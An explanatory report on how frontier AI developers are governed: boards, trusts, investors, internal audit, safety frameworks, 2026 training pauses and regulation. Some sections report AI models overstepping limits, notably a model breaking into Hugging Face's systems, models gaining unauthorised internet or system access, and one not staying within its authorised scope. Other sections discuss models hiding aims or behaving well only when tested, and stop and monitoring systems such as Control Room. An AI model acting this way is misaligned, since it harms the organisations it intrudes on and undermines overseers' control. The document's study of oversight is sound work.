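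Meta's shareholders had sought $8 billion but settled for $190 million. Al Bayan's *زوكربيرغ تحت الضغط.. 190 مليون دولار لتفادي المحاكمة التاريخية*, an Arabic report on the terms, explains that the directors' liability insurance covered the settlement. About 30% went to the shareholders' lawyers, plus $4.8 million in expenses, which left roughly $128 million for Meta. The board also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection. Those changes may matter more than the money, since the directors paid none of it personally.

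### The states' settlement over children's safety

In August 2026 Meta agreed to a far larger settlement, worth up to $17 billion over ten years. Shareholders had no part in it. A coalition of 29 states had sued in 2023, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey tried the case for the rest, according to Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* (2026). The states accused Meta of knowing the risks when it designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, and of hiding those risks from the public.

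The legal grounds were state consumer protection laws and the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13. Neither concerns directors' duties. Meta denied the allegations and settled in the second week of the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also heard Musk's case against OpenAI, still had to approve the settlement.

Meta promised to change its products as well as pay. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. An independent auditor will have broad access to company information and can talk directly to the attorneys general. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the daily limit would drop to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreed to similar terms, and that Meta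 would then pay more. Tying the stricter limit to competitors' agreement reduces the commercial disadvantage of being the only platform to restrict itself.

Meta's shareholders had a chance to act on the same problem three months earlier, when they voted at the May meeting on a proposal for a report on tying executives' pay partly to child safety improvements. It won 3.4% of the vote, and only 11.1% even excluding Zuckerberg's shares. The settlement is therefore evidence of what states can achieve with a statute to enforce, but little evidence that shareholders protect the public. Shareholders may still react to the settlement, because a large penalty gives them grounds to ask what the directors knew. The privacy suit followed the $5 billion fine in much the same way.

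### Musk's control of xAI

xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. Its registered purpose was "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe", as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded in July 2025. By then the entry was out of date. In August 2025 CNBC reported from Nevada records that xAI had dropped the form by May 2024. A developer had given up its legal commitment to a public purpose, and an organisation that specialises in tracking such commitments apparently hadn't noticed.

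The Future of Life Institute also claimed that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that departs from its purpose. The claim is weakly sourced, since one of the references is a web article about versions of xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI's owners could end any protection that benefit corporation status offered, and Musk controlled the company.

xAI later merged with X, formerly Twitter, and then with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. When SpaceX filed to list its shares in May 2026, Musk had 85.1% of the votes, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported. He owned 12.3% of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, according to investingLive (2026). An amended prospectus in June put his share after the listing at more than 82%.

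SpaceX's share sale barely affected Musk's control. The company planned to sell about 556 million Class A shares with one vote each, while Musk holds 5.22 billion Class B shares with ten votes each. The new investors were to pay as much as $75 billion for about 1% as many votes as he has through Class B alone. JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reports that the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension refused to buy the shares because of the concentration of control. Other investors apparently accepted the terms because they trust Musk's record.

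Musk has a stronger position than any other founder discussed here. He can elect SpaceX's directors alone and is its chief executive and chairman, while no single founder controls the votes at Anthropic or Alphabet. If SpaceX's safety staff objected to a Grok release, everyone they could appeal to inside the company would be someone Musk could remove. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's oversight cases don't bind the courts most likely to hear a suit against its directors.

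### Partners that supply money and computing power

Investors in a private startup usually bargain for more power than the shareholders of a listed company have. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms get board seats and preferred shares with special rights, often including a veto over major decisions. If the startup later has to raise money at a lower valuation, the new investors may insist on converting the earlier investors' preferred shares into ordinary ones, or on appointing a new board.

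The largest partners of OpenAI and Anthropic accepted weaker formal rights. Microsoft never had a vote on OpenAI's nonprofit board, and Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without votes. Their influence comes from contracts. A January 2025 study by Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the agreements gave the investors some rights to be consulted or to control certain decisions, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The agreements also required the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services.

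A licence can give a business partner more power than a board seat. In November 2023, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology helped make the staff's threat to leave credible. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the companies extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models developed after AGI, until 2032. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which it would have to pay for even if its board wanted to slow the company down.

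Partners often pay in stages, and a developer that has planned its spending around the promised money has good reason to keep the partner happy. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, paid $1.25 billion initially and added the rest in March 2024. In September 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each new gigawatt of data centres came into use. The plan was not binding, and Nvidia later made a smaller investment instead.

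An invented example shows how this could affect a safety decision. A developer has $6 billion in cash and spends $1.5 billion a month more than it earns, so its money will last four months. A partner has promised another $5 billion once the next model is on sale. Then the staff find the power-grid weakness, which will take five months to fix. The company would run out of money a month before the payment arrived. The partner has no vote on the release and might not know about the problem, but the directors would have to find other funds or release the model before the fix was finished. It isn't publicly known whether any real contract ties payments to a release in this way.

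Partners could use the same leverage to demand caution, although a partner that profits from a model is not a neutral judge of whether it is ready. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint deployment safety board to review powerful models before release, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

Developers have reduced their dependence on any single partner by signing up several. Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, whose contract is worth $1.25 billion a month. Musk therefore controls one of a competitor's suppliers. Abusing that position would be expensive for him, because three months of Anthropic's payments come to $3.75 billion, equal to about 80% of SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

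## Who inside a company can stop a dangerous model?

A board can order its company to hold back a model, but most directors work part-time and learn about models from the executives they supervise. Someone lower in the company has to notice a danger and report it to a person with the authority to stop the model, who then has to act in time. Banks face a similar problem because the traders who take risks also know the most about them. AI policy researchers have proposed that developers copy the banks' solution.

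### The three lines

In the Three Lines Model, product teams manage their own risks, a separate risk function monitors them, and internal auditors check both. Most listed companies use this model, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. A chief risk officer often leads the risk function and tells the board how large the risks are. The auditors are independent of management and report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and their head advises the board on how reliable the chief risk officer's report is.

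In the earlier power-grid example, fixing the model costs $2 billion and a serious attack would cost the public $400 billion, so a delay is worthwhile for society if the chance of an attack is above 0.5%.

The engineers who trained the model test it, put the chance at 0.1% and recommend a release. The risk staff review the tests and find that the model had only an hour for each task and no hacking tools. A criminal could give it more time and better tools, so the risk staff repeat the tests with both and put the chance at 1%. The head of product thinks this is alarmist, and the chief executive has to choose between the two figures.

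Internal auditors would examine how each team reached its estimate, rather than produce a third. Suppose they find that the engineers used the same restrictive settings before each of the last four releases, and that managers twice overrode the risk staff without writing down why. The auditors report this to the board, which now has good reason to prefer the 1% figure.

This example assumes convenient timing. Internal auditors normally follow a plan that the board approves months ahead, so they would rarely examine a particular release in its final week. They would more likely discover the restrictive settings in a routine review earlier in the year, which would give the engineers time to change them before testing this model. The Three Lines Model also doesn't give anyone a veto, so a company that wants its risk staff to be able to block a release has to write that power into its own rules.

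### The case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the framework for ethics boards, argues for internal audit at frontier developers. He worries mainly that a company's own tests may be unreliable. The company may never test for some dangerous capabilities, and laboratory results may poorly predict how a model behaves in real use. The people who run the tests often want to release the model. A capable model might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

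Internal auditors could review how the company chooses its tests and sit in on discussions of worrying results. They could use early results to predict later ones, which would show how well the tests generalise. If they had enough technical skill, they could check for deception themselves.

Auditors could also check whether the company follows its frontier safety framework. When Schuett wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause is very expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Auditors could attend their meetings and interview them to see whether they took the question seriously. However, auditors don't decide what the framework contains, so they could not have stopped Anthropic from weakening its pause commitment when it rewrote its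 framework in February 2026.

Internal audit would also keep the board better informed. Schuett uses OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a cautionary example, though he admits it's hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything. It might at least have given the directors a source of evidence besides Sutskever's memo, much of which relied on one executive.

Finally, whistleblowers could report to internal auditors, as they could to an ethics board. If an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power but their manager wants to release it anyway, the engineer could go to the auditors, who are independent of that manager. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for auditors.

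Schuett also sets out three limits of internal audit, including friction and delay. Researchers may find audits annoying or fear that they will expose their mistakes. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessments, which could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, and notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example seems weak, because investors who punish an embarrassing launch may not reward a company for avoiding a rare disaster.

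Management can also capture internal audit. Auditors are formally independent, but senior executives often find informal ways to influence them, so Schuett wants companies to use external auditors and independent testers as well. Capture seems especially likely where a founder controls the board, as Musk does at SpaceX.

The third limit is that the benefits depend on having skilled people. Few candidates understand both auditing and frontier AI, so Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

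Evidence on internal audit from other industries is encouraging but indirect. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. However, well-run companies may be more likely to invest in auditors in the first place. Fraud is also common enough for auditors to learn from past cases, while they would have far less experience of AI disasters.

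### How a developer could set it up

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* breaks the proposal into four practical choices: what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what information auditors should see. The table summarises its comparison of what could be audited.

| Subject of the audit | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
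|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and filters that block harmful answers | Fast, as people find new ways around safeguards | High, since auditors may have to repeat tests |
| The systems around it | Security of the model's weights, access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve, escalate or override a decision | Slowest | Low, mostly extra reporting |

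These differences affect how often auditors should return. The paper cites an estimate that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a company would release about three models between annual audits, so findings about its January model would be a poor guide to its October model. An annual audit is more reasonable for governance, which changes less often.

The ratings are judgements, because AI developers have little experience to test them against. Governance audits may also look cheap partly because a company can pass a weak one by showing that it has a safety committee with written rules, which auditors can easily confirm. To learn whether executives listen to the committee, auditors would have to follow actual decisions from the first warning to the release, which takes longer and annoys more people.

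The paper favours a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. Employees are easier to trust with secrets, while outsiders are more independent and may have skills that the company's auditors lack. Auditors who can read code and system logs will find more than those who see only policies and organisation charts, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. The company could reduce this risk by limiting how long auditors have access, or by letting them examine sensitive material only in a secure environment.

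### Who decides under the safety frameworks?

The table compares who makes the main decisions under four developers' published frameworks. Anthropic's row describes its policy before the February 2026 rewrite, and Meta's describes its 2025 framework.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | The board's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates | The Foundation's safety committee oversees decisions and can halt a release |
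| Anthropic | Internal and outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Hears of the decision before the company acts, and approves changes to the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and research staff | An internal governance body, such as one of its two councils | None specified |
| Meta | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team, without named members | None specified |

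Under all four frameworks, executives, or groups of executives and employees, normally make the decision. OpenAI is the only one of the four companies with a board committee that clearly has the power to halt a release.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger safeguards, but the *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership reject these recommendations. The group also may not see every decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public, but says only that the results "may be reviewed" with the group.

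One advantage of Anthropic's arrangement is that it makes a particular officer responsible. In October 2024 the company gave the role to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of the seven founders who direct the Class F share. Executives are unlikely to ignore someone that senior. But he also leads research, so he holds two jobs that the Three Lines Model separates.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In July 2026 it put its safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, after the previous head of safety left, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say in design and launch decisions much earlier. He may be right, because problems are easier to fix early and researchers listen more readily to colleagues. But when research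 and safety conflict, one executive responsible for both may settle the matter before anyone more senior hears of it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test for these arrangements. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while that still helps. Those people must also answer for failing to do so. They want each company to publish a "governance map" that states who holds each power, who can override that person, and who must be told about the override. "Leadership" is too vague to meet this standard, though the Anthropic officer comes closer.

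Company structure can make it harder to tell who is responsible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, makes one subsidiary responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors. OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the framework and present important ones to those directors and to the Foundation's safety committee for oversight. The framework doesn't clearly require either body's approval.

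### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these procedures focus on a model's release, but a developer's staff often use a new model for months before customers do, and the company may never sell it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the practice to grow because a company can use AI to speed up its own research and get further ahead of its competitors, and may prefer not to show them what it has.

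Internal models may have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to code, computing power and other models. Stix and colleagues describe two main dangers. A model with hidden aims could help build its successors and gather resources without anyone noticing. Or the model could work as its developer intends and give a few people in the company enormous power, which democratic institutions would have little chance to detect or resist.

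Other industries offer precedents for regulating internal use. Rules on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides often apply during research, before anyone sells a product. A review of more than twenty passed or proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the EU found that courts could usually read "deploy" broadly enough to include internal use. But this is an argument about what the wording allows, and a company that disagreed could make a regulator prove it in court.

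Stix and colleagues want developers to extend their safety frameworks to internal use, test models for hidden aims before staff use them, and restrict access to those who need it. They propose two bodies to supervise this, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team. They also want companies to tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do. A board of employees would be as dependent on executives as the internal ethics boards discussed earlier. Telling a government agency seems more promising, since it would let someone outside the company object.

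OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has also monitored all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. Its narrower *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model will evade oversight. It does not cover the second danger, that executives could use an obedient model to gain power.

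### The stops of 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports two reasons: an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The second reason fits the rule on safeguards during development, so the written framework at least supported a stop.

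The second stop came in September, after a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of how it holds models back when they need more time to meet its safety standards.

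Anthropic also stopped some work. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

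These decisions show that developers can stop work on their most valuable models. They tell us much less about who inside the company can order a stop, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published who gave the orders or whether directors voted. Glaese came closest to speaking as the person in charge. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she said that staff could not continue the affected work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. But she may not have made the decision herself, and the hardest test of anyone's authority to stop a model would be a case where the chief executive objected.

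Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel's report, write that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In June the company's responders advised against stopping the test. The operating staff therefore had some of the evidence for about two months, but nobody decided to stop the test. A separate risk function that had to review such warnings might have caught the problem earlier, or it might have made the same mistake, since the people closest to the evidence misjudged it.

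OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a model. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report in The Insider, describes Control Room, a system that gives every research job an identifier. A model's software requests permission from Control Room before the model produces any output. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop until it recovers. A second AI model monitors models in training and can trigger a stop without waiting for a person. OpenAI credits this kind of monitoring with catching the September incident.

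Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the technical ability to stop a system from the institutional power to decide to stop it. Control Room greatly improves the technical ability. The published descriptions do not specify who may use it to stop a training run that senior researchers want to continue, or who decides when the run can restart. The restart decision matters because a company under commercial pressure could obey every automatic stop and still resume too early. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe, for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. The effectiveness of this requirement largely depends on whether the person who approves the safety case also wants the results.

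### What the law requires and what companies have pledged

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe the internal governance practices that put it into effect, but the Act lets them choose those practices and does not require a particular officer, committee or veto.

The law is more specific about information. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers and share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This provides some of what Schuett wanted from internal audit. Developers must also regularly send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial beside the $2 billion cost of delay in the power-grid example.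 The law therefore probably works mainly through publicity and the fear of later lawsuits.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It too lets each company choose who can stop a dangerous model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI regulates a company's internal organisation most closely. Developers that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether they handle systemic risk adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Internal audit is an obvious choice, but companies may use someone else. The code also bars the executive who monitors systemic risk from running research or product development. OpenAI's combined research and safety post would be hard to reconcile with this rule if Glaese were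 that executive. The company may have given the job to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* does not name anyone.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On paper, this resembles the Three Lines Model with an outside check added, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

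That month Dario Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could notice problems during training that auditors who visit once a year would probably miss.

Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the pledge but think that it leaves out what makes bank supervision work. Anthropic had cited bank supervisors as its model. They can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or take away a licence. The bank also cannot cut off their pay after a decision it dislikes. An embedded evaluator with none of this can only report a danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay outside supervisors from a fund to which all the developers contribute, and give them the power to halt three things:

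- a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- the release of a model above a set capability level;
- the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

In the power-grid example, such a supervisor could order the delay even if the chief executive and directors wanted to release the model, provided its hacking ability was above the set level. The supervisor might be wrong, and a needless delay would cost the company as much as a justified one. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that this judgement will remain difficult. They want a fast right of appeal and rules on how much evidence a stop requires.

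Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each developer to publish how long it takes to build a model and how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days and its one review team needs 120 days for each. When the fourth model is ready, on day 360, the team has finished reviewing only the first two. Unless the company hires another team or builds more slowly, it will be developing new models without knowing what was wrong with the last ones. They stress that these numbers don't measure safety, because a long review can still be a bad one.

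The evidence for these proposals is mostly historical analogy, including cases where oversight failed. Swiss supervisors had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but they never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt the idea.

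Rosenbacke and colleagues' strongest precedent is probably the New York clearing house, a club of banks that inspected its own members before the United States had a central bank. It could suspend or expel a bank that failed inspection. AI developers could likewise set up a supervisor by contract before any legislature acts, but a company that would lose a lot of money by stopping could withdraw from the contract or move the work to a country the contract does not cover. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore treat the contract as temporary and want legislation to replace it.

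## Do these structures hold when safety costs money?

A trust or a safety committee costs a company little until someone uses it to refuse a profitable release. Many legal scholars expect the people who guard a company's mission to give way at that point. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this the standard critique and add the opposite worry, that mission guardians may do too much. Other writers think that law or better design can fix the boards, or that only governments can manage the worst risks.

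### Will mission guardians give way?

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor who studies corporate governance, argues that most people who can supply as much capital as an AI developer needs want a return. The company therefore has to keep them willing to invest, whatever its charter says. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, he concludes that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". He didn't rule out a watertight design, but Board Agenda reported in December 2023 that he thought nobody had found one.

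Weiss explains how investors can apply this pressure without any votes. Startups raise money in stages, so an investor who wants the company to give safety less weight can wait until it needs its next round and set terms then. Technology companies that supply a startup can use their leverage in the same way, and a founder who is hard to replace can resist a focus on safety. OpenAI's dealings with SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, fit this account. SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company with one that had no cap, which seems to have partly motivated OpenAI's December 2024 restructuring plan. The nonprofit kept control in the end, but the cap was removed.

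Levine-Schnur and Ofir are just as pessimistic about companies that mix profit with a public purpose. In their view, directors meant to advance the public interest have "largely symbolic" influence because they usually have no shareholders behind them and no money to withhold.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes amoral drift to a different group. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term for listed companies. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a socially responsible company, planning to make it more profitable and less responsible. Even small shareholders who dislike the plan sell, because each knows that their own decision won't settle the outcome. Managers who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and drop the social aims before a bid arrives. Founders can protect a company by taking power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic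 did.

The Harvard piece argues that these companies defended themselves against the wrong people. Startups pay employees and some suppliers partly in shares because they have little cash. People paid this way become what the piece calls "superstakeholders", who want growth as much as any shareholder and can also cripple the company by leaving. Ordinary employees have reason to prefer a stable employer, but shares that might make them rich can change that. OpenAI's staff sold shares in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft had even more leverage as a supplier. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

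One remedy is to tie employees' shares to safety goals. Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $4 million, and releasing a model early would raise their value by 10%, or $400,000. Releasing early would also add ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost the engineer any shares tied to safety. If a quarter of the shares are tied, the expected loss is about $110,000, so the engineer still gains by releasing early. If all of them are tied, the expected loss is $440,000, and the engineer is slightly better off waiting.

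A scheme that ties pay to safety would need to cover a large share of people's pay and use a trustworthy measure of safety. A board that has drifted away from safety could change the measure, so the Harvard piece suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust. The timing problem is harder to fix, because shares of this kind usually pay out after three years and some dangers may take decades to appear.

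The piece also considers special kinds of debt that would let a startup pay its staff in cash. One kind is forgiven if the company meets its social goals. Another converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's stake and so gives them a reason to object to the change. Few investors want to lend on such terms, though, which seems to rule them out for companies that have to raise tens of billions of dollars.

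The events of November 2023 support the superstakeholder theory, because staff and Microsoft together forced OpenAI's board to back down. They fit less well with the claim that such directors are symbolic. The nonprofit's directors dismissed a popular chief executive without investor backing and nearly destroyed the business. They probably would not have tried to remove him if they had mostly expected to lose.

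### Ben & Jerry's and the opposite failure

Fried and Reiter describe mission guardians as "agents without principals". Nobody can replace them, and no company can design pay that rewards them for achieving a goal as open-ended as benefiting society. They are therefore free to neglect the mission or to pursue it recklessly. Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted.

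Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it partly to support progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and the consumer goods company Unilever bought the company in 2000. The deal gave Ben & Jerry's a board with eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them, and the other nine directors chose their own colleagues and successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

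For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, grew more concerned with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", which the board publicly disowned.

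The reaction mostly hurt Unilever. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. The licensee, Avi Zinger, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, although the directors had tried to stop those sales.

The board sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which set a nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge both changes.

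Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper discusses. He doesn't name the dispute or the side that called him. Most of the facts above come from court filings and press reports that anyone can check, but the paper's judgements about who behaved unreasonably call for a little more caution.

Some of those judgements are open to question. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then, so it's unclear how much of the fall the boycott caused. The directors also gained something from later settlements, in which Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups and $2 million a year, for at least ten years, to support Palestinian almond farmers. The board has since accused the company of breaking both promises.

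More basically, the directors may have failed because they had too little power. They could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled operations and could transfer the Israeli business without their consent. A board with full control could have ended the sales, which would have been worse for Unilever's investors but would have achieved what the directors thought the mission required. The case is therefore good evidence that it is dangerous to divide power over the same decision between guardians and owners, but weaker evidence that guardians tend to defeat their own purposes.

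Fried and Reiter treat OpenAI's crisis as a second example. Investors nearly lost everything, Altman stayed, and safety-minded researchers eventually left, so the company may well have become less safe. Whether the example fits depends on why the directors acted. If they fired Altman mainly because they no longer trusted what he told them, as the WilmerHale investigation suggests, their aim was honest oversight rather than slower development. They still failed, but it's harder to say that they achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

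### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Mission bodies control some very successful companies. Fried and Reiter discuss two that have outside investors, the American chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and argue that neither should reassure investors in OpenAI.

A charitable trust holds roughly 80% of Hershey's votes and uses its income from the company to support a school. The trustees have a duty to maintain that income, and they would breach that duty by choosing directors who put other aims before profit. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors must put shareholders first. Novo Nordisk's foundation appoints most of the company's directors. One of the foundation's aims is to give the company a stable basis for business and research, which it can achieve just by keeping control. Its other aims are to support medical research,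 diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian work, which all need money from the company.

In both companies, more profit serves the mission, but OpenAI's Foundation may have to refuse profit to serve its mission. This distinction is convincing, and it also means that Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia are not reassuring examples, because none of them has outside investors whose interests could conflict with the mission.

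OpenAI may become more like Hershey over time, though. The Foundation's directors decide which causes receive the money from its stake in the company, and Fried and Reiter accept that this could make the directors less willing to sacrifice profit. If the Foundation comes to see itself mainly as a grant-making body, as its chairman described it in court, its interests will move closer to those of the Hershey trust. Investors would have less to fear from it, but it would also do less to protect the public.

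### Can better design make them work?

Defenders of the public benefit corporation argue that its directors can give up profit openly, repeatedly and at great expense, while directors of an ordinary company can usually get away with sacrifices that are small, inconspicuous or occasional. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports the opposing view, that the form is nearly redundant because judges already defer to ordinary directors. How much the form matters probably depends on the decision. It would hardly matter for a two-week delay, which an ordinary board could also justify, but it would matter much more if a board refused for years to sell its most profitable model.

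The designers of Anthropic's trust wanted directors whom investors could not easily replace. The original supermajority clause was meant to protect against bad trustees. Fried and Reiter defend the clause because they think the threat of removal discourages unreasonable behaviour. They doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really in danger, partly because of the public criticism that would follow.

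That defence works best when everyone agrees about the danger. In the power-grid example, investors who care about humanity could still regard the trustees as alarmist and remove them, if they sincerely believed the engineers' estimate of the danger rather than the risk staff's much higher one.

Fan and Nguyen would rely on law instead of each company's own governance design. They point out that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 after a series of other departures over safety. They take the departures as a sign that nonprofit control wasn't working. They propose changing state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board, much as listed companies must have an audit committee.

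Fan and Nguyen propose a committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. With help from inside and outside specialists, the committee would monitor the risks of the company's models, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular audits and hold managers accountable for the results. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost startups money they would rather spend on building models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

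Such a committee could make sure the directors saw both estimates of the chance of an attack and understood why they differed. But Fan and Nguyen give it no power to order a delay, so the full board could hear its advice and release the model anyway. They also suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of suitable candidates, which would give an investors' organisation some influence over who supervises the companies its members fund.

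An AI developer that disliked the new committee could also easily escape a state's law by moving its legal home to another state, as SpaceX did. The requirement would work much better in federal law, or as a condition of doing business in a state as large as California.

### The case for leaving it to governments

Tallarita thinks good corporate governance can help during a transition but can't permanently replace public control of catastrophic risks. According to Board Agenda, he argues that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He therefore wants the government to accept its "inevitable role" quickly.

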